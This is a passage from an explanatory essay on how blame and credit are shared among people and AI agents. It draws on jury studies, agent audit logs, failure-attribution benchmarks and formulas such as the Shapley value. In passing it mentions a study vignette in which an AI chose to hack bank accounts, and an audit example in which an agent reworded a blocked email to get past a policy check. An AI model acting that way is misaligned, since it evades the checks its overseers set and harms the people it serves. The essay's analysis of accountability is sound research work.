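In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim's or user's share of the blame rose noticeably once the AI was removed. Much of this was proportional scaling, but in 27 per cent the share rose by more than scaling would explain. A jury given no instructions about the agent's share may therefore assign part of it to the person who suffered the loss. In the data-loss case, participants ended up assigning an average of 41 per cent of the blame to the shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

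Participants were much better at ranking the parties than at measuring their shares of fault, so the order of a panel's percentages is likely to be more trustworthy than the numbers themselves. Participants had also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. When those answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a participant had given identical answers about two parties, the two shares were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, not much more than the 27 per cent expected from shuffling.

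Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a legal rule with a threshold, for example that victims who are at least half at fault recover nothing. Participants could see how their percentages would change the payments. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people taught rules without a threshold. One participant cut the victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 per cent and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming without evidence that it had told the user the manuscript would be safe. Most people kept their original percentages, but those who changed them and gave reasons did not mention the money.

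### Professionals who disagree with an AI

An AI that gives correct advice can increase the blame on a professional who rejects it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to judge lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 56 per cent sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed without using AI. The share was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

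Bernstein suspects that many people think AI is always right. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears are wrong reduced the proportion siding against the radiologist from half to a third.

The same team later asked 282 people about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the warning. The diagnosis was wrong and the patient suffered brain damage in both versions, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for reading the scan independently. AJMC (2026) points out that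 nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

Onlookers show a similar bias towards agreement when they judge treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 Americans about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans. They also tested 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

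Participants rated how reasonable a doctor was to accept or reject an AI's recommendation of either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave a doctor who accepted the recommendation 5.45 out of 7 and one who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended a non-standard dose, the scores were about the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, so a doctor who insisted on the standard dose against the AI's advice was judged no more reasonable than one who followed the advice. German physicians also thought accepting a standard recommendation was more reasonable than rejecting it, with scores of 6.03 and 5.31. All these differences are less than a point, and participants were rating reasonableness, so we can't convert the scores into chances of losing a lawsuit.

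A professional who fears a lawsuit is usually safest agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. The recruiting director who felt that only decisions against the AI's recommendation had to be defended seems to have judged other people's reactions correctly.

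When an AI corrects a person's mistake, the person's reputation still suffers. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan and combined the results with earlier data on academic advisers. Participants trusted a technician or adviser less after a mistake, even if an AI corrected it, while their trust in the AI hardly changed. The study measured trust rather than blame.

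### Who earns the credit?

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that using AI makes credit harder to earn without making blame any easier to avoid. Co-author Danaher (2023) quotes the core of the argument, which is that a person has to contribute something such as effort or talent to deserve credit for a good result, but can deserve blame for a bad one just by being reckless or negligent. Someone who asks an AI for a medical leaflet and publishes it unread has done almost nothing to earn praise if it is excellent, but is plainly at fault if it gives a dangerous dose. The engineer who approved 400 database changes in minutes is in much the same position.

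The asymmetry is strongest for careless users. Someone who spends a week directing the AI and checking the leaflet has contributed effort and judgement, and is less to blame for an error they missed. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that people who rely more on AI face more potential blame and less potential praise. The reduced praise follows from the argument, but the increased blame follows only if AI also leads people to take more risks or produce more work that can go wrong.

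In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea on 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text alone, with an ordinary language model, or with a model trained on that person's own earlier writing. They generally gave more credit for a helpful text when the model was personalised. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. As the theory predicts, credit depended on how much of the user's own work went into the text, while blame mostly did not. But British participants blamed people more for using either model than for working alone, which goes further than the theory, since it leaves the standard for blame unchanged.

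He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked which kinds of contribution earn credit for the AI itself. They gave 155 employees of a large technology company a writing task with an imaginary partner. Half had a human colleague and half an AI. Participants chose how to credit their partner, and the researchers converted their answers into a scale from −3, for no credit, through 0, for equal authorship, to +3, for sole authorship. Some of the averages were:

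| Partner's contribution | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 |
| Adding new ideas | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Writing about half the text | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Turning notes into a coherent text | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Writing the whole text | 2.70 | 2.05 |

The AI usually received less credit than a colleague for the same contribution, although the differences for new ideas and for turning notes into text were not statistically significant. Contributions to content received more credit than improvements to form. An AI also received more credit when it took the initiative, scoring 2.48 for writing a complete text without being asked and 1.85 for writing it on request. Similarly, an AI receives more blame when it chooses the means.

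Some participants reserved credit for people because someone has to answer for the work. One wanted to be able to contact the author afterwards, and did not see how to contact an AI. Others based credit on effort, or on having the idea and writing the prompt. Participants were judging a text they had supposedly helped to write, which probably made them more generous to the human side. Nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI at work, so the group is not typical of onlookers.

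He and colleagues used a scale on which whatever the AI loses, the user gains. This seems to contradict the idea that AI users earn less credit, but someone may deserve more credit for working with an AI than with a colleague, and still less than for working alone. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) avoided the fixed total by asking 602 people about the author and the assistant separately. The more help a novelist had received, the less credit participants gave the novelist, whether the help came from a person or an AI. But they gave an AI assistant less credit than a human one for the same help. The novelist did not receive the credit withheld from the AI, so some of it went to nobody, as in Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap.

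### From vignettes to verdicts

Nobody seems to have compared these judgements with verdicts in similar cases involving AI, and few such verdicts exist. Most malpractice suits settle out of court, and the rest can take years, which is one reason researchers invent cases, according to Penn State. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a real jury cannot assign a percentage of the blame to the AI, so its verdict would not show how much the jurors blamed the AI.

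Vignettes also state as fact what the parties in a trial would dispute. Participants in the bank study knew that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts and that the developer had skipped its tests. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had harmed the patient, and asked them only whether it was reasonable. Jurors would hear rival experts on both the harm and the reasonableness, and would then have to persuade one another. If 53 per cent of people judging alone find against a radiologist, a jury drawn from them would probably start almost evenly divided, and its verdict would depend on the discussion. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a second reading reduces blame than of how often it would win the case for the radiologist.

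Real juries may also pay more attention to consequences than mock jurors do. Best and Donohue (2012) found that American juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in places where doing so would bar compensation than in places without such a cut-off. The cases may have differed in other ways, but those jurors saw a real injured person, while the people in the experiment who did not change their percentages had only read a paragraph about one.

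## Can the records of an agentic workflow show who caused a failure?

After a real failure, somebody has to find out who did what, unlike in a vignette. Film arbiters can work from dated drafts with the writers' names on the cover. The nearest equivalent in an agentic workflow is the log, a record of the agents' messages, the tools they used and the results.

Unlike a draft, which contains the writer's contribution, a log entry only describes an act and may leave out the detail an investigator needs most. Engineers usually design logs to help them repair software, which takes less information than deciding who should pay for the damage.

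### What a usable record must hold

To investigate the deleted customer records, the retailer would need a log that answers at least these questions:

| Question | What the log must contain | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave each instruction? | The exact wording, the sender and the time, including instructions from one agent to another | "Old" could mean inactive for two years or for ten |
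| What did the agent see? | The files, query results and messages it read before acting | A wrong date in the database might explain the mistake |
| Which tool did it call? | The full command and the result, including failed and blocked attempts | The agent may have tried something safer first |
| Who approved? | The name, the time and what was on the screen | The engineer may have seen 400 changes or a one-line summary |
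| Under what permissions? | What the agent could reach, who allowed it and until when | The manager may have granted access months earlier |

Existing logs often don't show who caused a failure. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or got around the rules.

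Under their framework, an auditor must be able to establish what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Compliance can also be undecidable. If the retailer requires approval for every deletion of live data but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many entries of the same kind are added.

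### Who started the task?

Agents can also pass work to other agents, which makes it easy to lose track of where an action began. In another example from Nian and colleagues, Agent A delegates a task to Agent B. B uses another company's add-on to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system picked the add-on during the run. An investigator would naturally start with B, just as reporters start with the person at the controls.

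The framework has two measures of how well a log preserves chains of responsibility. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain the auditor can recover.

Suppose the retailer's engineer instructs a planning agent, which instructs a database agent, which calls a deletion tool. If the log records all four members of this chain for 300 of the 400 changes, but only the last two for the other 100, completeness is 75 per cent and average depth is (300 × 4 + 100 × 2) ÷ 400 = 3.5. If the log omitted only the engineer, but did so every time, completeness would fall to zero while average depth would still be 3. A high score on either measure doesn't guarantee that the log shows the full chain behind a particular failure, because the 100 changes with incomplete chains might be the ones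 that deleted live records.

Better logging seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a program called Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, far less than a language model usually takes to respond. But Aegis is more reliable at recording which agent made a call than which people and agents were behind it, so it doesn't solve the problem of Agent A. The researchers built the tools they tested, and they have not yet audited a deployed system from beginning to end.

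### Finding the decisive step

A complete log may still be too long for anyone to read closely. Researchers have therefore tried to automate failure attribution, identifying the agent and the step that caused a workflow to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which teams of AI agents tried to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. Nearly all the systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

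The researchers call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned failure into success, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it adjusted to the correction. This is close to the test of causation that Thompson starts from. If a run has several decisive errors, they treat the earliest as the right answer.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each. They were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with the experts' judgement, including on the cases they were unsure about.

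Zhang, Yin and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. Showing a model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Going through the log step by step worked best for naming the step, but its average accuracy was 14.2 per cent, barely above the roughly 12 per cent for random guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell almost to zero.

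Agent accuracy is the easier measure because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent. The database case has only one agent, so the retailer would learn nothing from a method that correctly named it.

### Running it again

A log can suggest which step caused a failure, but testing this directly requires correcting the step and running the rest of the workflow again. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method, called counterfactual replay, to label failures without human experts. An analysing agent receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, without giving away the whole solution, and the system continues from the corrected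 step. The first correction that leads to success identifies the decisive error.

They also did the reverse, corrupting a randomly chosen step in successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model to find errors by reading logs, without replaying anything. The model identified the right step in 37.3 per cent of the Who&When failures from automatically generated teams and 20.7 per cent of those from a team designed by hand.

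Agents vary from one run to the next, so a corrected run may succeed by luck. An investigator also needs to restore the system exactly as it was, which is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a test system at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies from each snapshot always behaved identically to one another. But they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the system's tools were set to fail at random 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The snapshots had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

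This test shows that agreement among replays is poor evidence that they reproduce what happened. It doesn't show that replays usually blame the wrong step, because it used a fixed program in place of an AI model and the differences never changed the final result. Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that runs on the developer's computers, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a statistical comparison of repeated runs, as long as someone also measures how closely an unaltered replay matches the original.

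### Following a mistake through the handoffs

An agent that repeats an error may have inherited it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart of all the US presidents' birthplaces. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Any later agent that names Quincy is also wrong, but the agent that misread the result introduced the error.

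BLADE first reconstructs how the events in a log depend on one another. It uses a model called Jev to identify which earlier event each event most probably depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, and keeps connections with a probability of at least 30 per cent. It then selects up to two likely sources for each event and classifies how the agent used them: faithfully, by introducing an error (a "breach"), by passing on an existing error, or by repairing one. Finally, Jev takes the whole log and these findings as input and selects the decisive step, which can be any step, even one with no breach.

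The connections alone gave mixed results. Adding the findings about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of failures where Guo and colleagues tested this. The method cost roughly $1.90 for all 1,228 failures.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the log to a language model and trains a smaller network to recognise the decisive step from the model's internal activity. This method scores best on some failures, but it only ranks the steps and gives no reasons that an accused person could dispute.

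### Accurate enough to discipline someone?

The table shows how far the scores have risen. ErrorProbe is a rival method that Guo and colleagues adapted for comparison. Who&When Pro is a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors, so they knew where each one was.

| Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 66.7% (BLADE) | 54.0% (BLADE) |
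| Who&When, hand-designed team | 63.8% (ErrorProbe) | 33.3% (ReCast) |
| Who&When Pro, hand-designed team | 84.0% (BLADE) | 80.9% (BLADE) |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks from many systems | – | 91.4% (ReCast) |

These may not be the highest scores, because *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports better step accuracy than its competitors on both parts of Who&When. The 91.4 per cent comes from a model trained on other failures in the same benchmark, and planted errors are probably easier to recognise than natural ones. Scores on natural failures are a better guide for employers and insurers.

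On those, the best methods in the table name the wrong agent about a third of the time and the wrong step between about half and two-thirds of the time. Those error rates are far too high to justify disciplining someone. A breach finding alone would be even weaker evidence. On Who&When, only 11.9 per cent of the decisions that BLADE marked as breaches were the decisive step, so a manager who treated each finding as proof of who caused the failure would usually be wrong.

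The methods are more useful for repairing systems. Even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified which member of the hand-designed team made the most decisive errors overall, although they were often wrong about single failures. An engineer can then try to improve that agent, and no one is harmed if the diagnosis is mistaken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, still advises keeping people involved in failure attribution.

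Higher scores would not remove the main obstacle, which is that the benchmarks test whether a method can identify the AI agent that made the error. They include no people who grant permissions or hurriedly approve a plan. If we applied the rule about the earliest decisive error to the people in the database case, we would blame the operations manager rather than the engineer, only because the access came before the approval. We might even blame the developer, if a confirmation box would have prevented the loss. The rule makes sense for debugging, since fixing an early error prevents everything that follows, but it is no reason to excuse the engineer. Even when errors are planted, a run can have several acceptable answers, as *DeFA* (2026) notes of some runs in Who&When Pro.

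The cause may also predate the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent when each task started from a correct version, but only 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier tasks. An investigator who read only the last agent's log would probably blame that agent for much of the difference.

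### Decisions that users do not notice

Logs can also help to separate a person's decisions from an agent's. The retailer's engineer asked for "old" records to be deleted, and somebody had to decide what "old" meant. If the agent chose a cut-off date and the engineer never noticed, the engineer would sincerely describe the whole task as their own idea.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a method for finding such choices. A language model breaks each goal in a conversation into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check. It then traces who introduced each requirement and which earlier messages influenced it. If an AI's question or draft leads the user to add a requirement, CoTrace counts this as indirect influence.

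In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI systems did almost all the work of carrying out the tasks but only 11 to 26 per cent of the work of shaping goals. They rarely set the overall direction. Their share of the goal-shaping rose as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

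Vague instructions leave more for the AI to decide. In simulations, assistants introduced 31 per cent of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70 per cent when the simulated user gave only loose directions. An agent's choice of cut-off date could therefore be partly the engineer's doing, because a precise request would have specified the date.

The same study found that autonomous agents introduced fewer requirements than chatbots (24.5 versus 42.9 per cent in one comparison). The chatbots had to send a message before using a tool, so they had more chances to propose things, while the agents mostly reported what they had already done. An agent that acts without discussing its plans may make just as many choices, but they will be harder to find in the conversation.

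Ten people then planned trips with an AI and looked at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations. After seeing it, they lowered their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine said they had noticed something new. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study is very small, and Kim, Mindel and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed people.

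Asking the user afterwards is not a reliable substitute for a log. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research by Zindulka and others in which workers often forgot whether they or an AI had produced something, especially when both had worked on the same task. Fact-finders at the NIH rely on interviews to fill gaps in the written record, but the engineer might also misremember who produced what.

Even a clear analysis doesn't determine what anyone deserves. Kim, Mindel and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the same student's conversations with an AI. The two reviewers found broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave the student's assignment a score of 0 and the other left it at 100.

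### Labels on code

Software projects have a simpler way to record AI assistance. Most of them use Git, a program that stores each change to the code as a "commit" with an author, a date and a message. Some developers and coding agents add a line to the message that names the AI tool. An invented example might read:

> Remove customer records after seven years of inactivity
> Assisted-by: coding agent, version 4

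The label shows that an AI was involved and, if the version is accurate, which one. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, the project could use the label to find other changes by that model. But the label would be the same whether the agent corrected a comma or wrote 2,000 lines. It doesn't show who chose seven years, what the agent had read or whether a person checked the result. It has the same weakness as "Formal analysis: Lund" in a contributor statement, and gives even less detail.

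A commit without an AI label may still contain AI-written code, because a developer can copy code from a chatbot and commit it as their own. Labels also cover only changes to code. If an agent deletes customer records directly from a live database, there may be no commit to label. Some projects add a human sign-off, but it doesn't show how carefully that person read the code.

### Who keeps the log, and who is in it?

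The organisation that runs the agents normally keeps the log, and it may have a lot to lose if the contents come out. AWS, for example, never published its report on the Kiro outage. Screenwriters keep their own dated copies of drafts, but an engineer who has just lost access to the company's systems probably has no records of their own.

Technical protection can reduce this problem. In the stronger systems that Nian and colleagues describe, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. A digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. These methods can expose later tampering, but they can't recover what the company chose not to record. The evidence may also be split between firms. The retailer could hold the approvals and permissions while the developer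 holds the model's inputs and outputs. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records as an unsolved problem.

A fuller log also reduces the privacy of the people in it. If it contains everything the agent read, it may preserve copies of the customer records that the retailer wanted to delete. Data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR require organisations to limit the personal data they keep, and Nian and colleagues concede that they have not worked out how to reconcile this requirement with detailed audit records.

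Workers also have reason to worry. A log that times every approval could give the engineer a strong defence by showing that they had ten minutes to read 400 changes. But it would also let a manager rank engineers by speed and press the slow ones to hurry, making another careless approval more likely. Kim, Mindel and colleagues think their method is most appropriate when users have consented to the use of their logs, but consent means less when an employer asks for it. A company could instead open the logs only to investigate actual harm and give the workers concerned their own copy, though it would have to resist using the data for anything else.

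Suppose the retailer has a perfect log, and it shows that the agent misread a date at step 212. That locates the error but doesn't settle whether the developer should have caught the weakness in testing, whether the manager had been told to remove the access, or whether the engineer could have refused to approve the plan without missing a deadline. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) says that traces of contributions "can provide evidence for accountability decisions, but do not resolve them". Somebody still has to compare what each person did with what they should have done, and the agent's log is unlikely to include what each person's job required.

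## Can shares of blame be calculated?

Computer scientists and economists have proposed several formulas for dividing responsibility among people who caused a harm together. Most compare what happened with what would have happened if some of those people had acted differently. A log only covers what happened, so somebody has to estimate the alternative outcomes.

Suppose the investigators of the deleted customer records agree that the deployer's broad permissions, the developer's missing confirmation step and the reviewer's hasty approval all fell short of due care. They then estimate what the retailer would have lost if only some of the three parties had fallen short:

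| Who fell short | Loss |
|---|---|
| Deployer only | $100,000 |
| Deployer and reviewer | $200,000 |
| Deployer and developer | $600,000 |
| All three, as happened | $900,000 |
| Any group without the deployer | $0 |

The last figure is zero because an agent that cannot reach live data cannot delete it, however careless everybody else is.

### Whose conduct was decisive?

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If no set of changes would make the person's act matter, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for him is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. When he wins 11–0, five other supporters would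 have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. A person's degree of responsibility is therefore lower, but not zero, when somebody else would have done the same thing anyway.

In the database case, the scores depend on how we describe the harm:

| Description of the harm | Deployer | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer lost some money | 1 | 0 | 0 |
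| It lost more than $150,000 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It lost more than $500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It lost the full $900,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any one of the three could have kept the loss below $900,000 by taking care, so each was decisive for the loss reaching that amount. Only the deployer could have prevented a loss altogether. The reviewer's care alone would not have kept the loss to $150,000 or less, because $600,000 would still have been lost. But if the developer had also taken care, the reviewer's care would have determined whether the loss was $200,000 or $100,000. The reviewer therefore gets a score of 1/2 for a loss of more than $150,000, because one other change, the developer's care, is needed to make the reviewer decisive.

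The engineer would want to call the harm "a loss of more than $500,000", and the developer would want to call it "a loss". The definition gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. The scores also aren't shares, since three parties can each score 1. That would suit Kiener's view of answerability, but the retailer can't use such scores to split a bill. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

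### What the parties believed, and what care would have cost

These scores don't depend on what anyone knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degrees of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

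Suppose the engineer thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the agent could not reach live data, which would make a hasty approval harmless, and a 10 per cent chance that the situation was as it turned out to be. The engineer's degree of blame for the full loss is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the approval screen displayed the agent's permissions, the retailer could reply that the engineer should have known, which would raise the figure to 1. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor in the same position who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. They leave open whose version of the beliefs to use, which is mostly what the two sides would argue about.

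We also tend to excuse people who could have prevented a harm only at great cost. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts from an earlier formula that allows for this. For each alternative action, the formula multiplies the reduction in the chance of harm by (N − c)/N, where c is the action's extra cost and a larger N makes cost count less. The highest result is the person's degree of blameworthiness.

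Suppose that reading all 400 changes would have taken the engineer 13 hours and cut the chance of the loss by 80 percentage points, while asking the agent which tables it would touch would have taken half an hour and cut the chance by 60 points. If N is 20 hours, the full reading scores 0.8 × 7/20 = 0.28 and the question scores 0.6 × 19.5/20 = 0.59, so the engineer is mainly to blame for not asking. If N is 100 hours, the full reading scores 0.70 and the question 0.60, so the engineer is mainly to blame for not spending 13 hours reading the changes. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that the right N depends on the situation.

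Friedenberg and Halpern's own contribution is a way to assess the blameworthiness of groups. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman is nearly certain that ten others will overfish, so he can correctly say that his restraint would have changed nothing, and his blameworthiness is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern first rate the blameworthiness of the group, based on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. They then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

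### Averaging over every order

A simpler way to divide the $900,000 would be to charge each party with whatever it could have prevented by itself. The deployer would owe $900,000, the developer $700,000 and the reviewer $300,000, for a total of $1.9 million, which is $1 million too much. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same difficulty with mistakes in an agent's run. If a failure took two mistakes, testing them one at a time can make each seem either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on what the investigator assumes about the other.

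The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his solution in 1953. We imagine the parties' failures happening one after another and note how much each adds to the loss. Then we do this for every possible order and take the average. In thousands of dollars, the database case gives:

| Order | Deployer adds | Developer adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, developer, reviewer | 100 | 500 | 300 |
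| Deployer, reviewer, developer | 100 | 700 | 100 |
| Developer, deployer, reviewer | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Developer, reviewer, deployer | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer, deployer, developer | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| Reviewer, developer, deployer | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **467** | **317** | **117** |
| **Share of the loss** | **52%** | **35%** | **13%** |

The orders are imaginary, so the deployer does not pay more merely because it granted the access months earlier. The shares add up to the loss, apart from rounding. Nobody has to choose between "some money" and "the full amount", because the calculation uses the size of the loss in every combination.

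We can also reach these figures in a way that makes the method's assumptions easier to see. The deployer's failure alone causes a loss of 100. Combining it with the developer's failure causes a further 500, and combining it with the reviewer's causes a further 100. The last 200 occurs only when all three fail. The Shapley value divides each of these amounts equally among the parties whose failures caused it. It therefore treats a developer who ignored alarming test results the same as one who made an honest mistake.

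In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) address this with a weighted version, in which a party that is more at fault takes more of each joint amount. They argue that it corresponds to a two-step procedure in American legal guidance, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. If a panel considered the reviewer half as much at fault as either of the others, the shares would be 497, 330 and 73. The panel would still have to decide the weights itself, because the formula does not supply them.

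Equal division also gives an odd result for Kiener's two assassins. Each gets half the blame, whether either bullet alone would have killed the victim or both were needed. Chockler and Halpern distinguish these cases, giving each assassin a score of 1/2 if one bullet was enough and 1 if both were needed. An equal split makes sense if the assassins have to compensate the victim's family, but hardly anyone would say that each was guilty of half a murder.

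### What should a fair rule guarantee?

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, set out conditions that a rule for dividing blame might have to meet. The main ones are:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole loss |
| Validity | The shares never add up to more than the loss |
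| Rationality | No group pays more than it could have prevented |
| Symmetry | Parties that contribute equally pay equally |
| Invariance | A party whose conduct never makes a difference pays nothing |
| Contribution monotonicity | A party that adds more to the loss in every combination never pays less |
| Performance monotonicity | A party that acts in a way that improves the result never pays more |
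| Blackstone consistency | Doubt about what the parties did never increases anyone's share |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. But it does not satisfy performance monotonicity, so it can punish people for doing the right thing. Suppose a developer can supply a reliable or an unreliable agent, and an engineer can carry out an expensive manual check. The total costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

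| | No check | Manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent | 0 | 40 |
| Unreliable agent | 100 | 90 |

The agent is unreliable, so the engineer reduces the cost from 100 to 90 by checking, which is the best anyone in that job could do. Yet checking raises the engineer's Shapley share from 5 to 20, because half of the calculation covers the case in which the developer had supplied a reliable agent and the check would have wasted 40. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which one program could overrule another's moves. The program that could overrule did not receive the least blame when it responded best to its partner's actual behavior.

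They also prove that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. This is compatible with *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, a law and economics study which finds that the Shapley value gives people the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. The two results seem to conflict, but the study considers an equilibrium, in which everyone responds sensibly to everyone else, while the engineer in my table of costs is stuck with a bad agent.

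Triantafyllou and colleagues propose their own rule, average participation, which gives up efficiency and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. For every group of parties, it takes the amount the group could have prevented, divides this equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages over all groups. In the database case, the deployer would pay $300,000, the developer $264,000 and the reviewer $207,000, leaving $129,000 unassigned. The engineer would pay much more than under the Shapley value, even though the rule assigns less blame in total.

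The Blackstone condition is named after the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose investigators can say only that a careful reviewer would have reduced the loss to between $400,000 and $800,000. The reviewer's Shapley share then ranges from $183,000 down to $50,000. To be sure of not overcharging anyone, we would have to charge each party the lowest plausible amount, which is $433,000 for the deployer, $283,000 for the developer and $50,000 for the reviewer. That leaves $133,000 unassigned, which whoever suffered the loss has to bear.

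These rules measure a group's average performance. A follow-up, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), examines specific events, which are what people usually argue about after an accident.

### How much does the person add?

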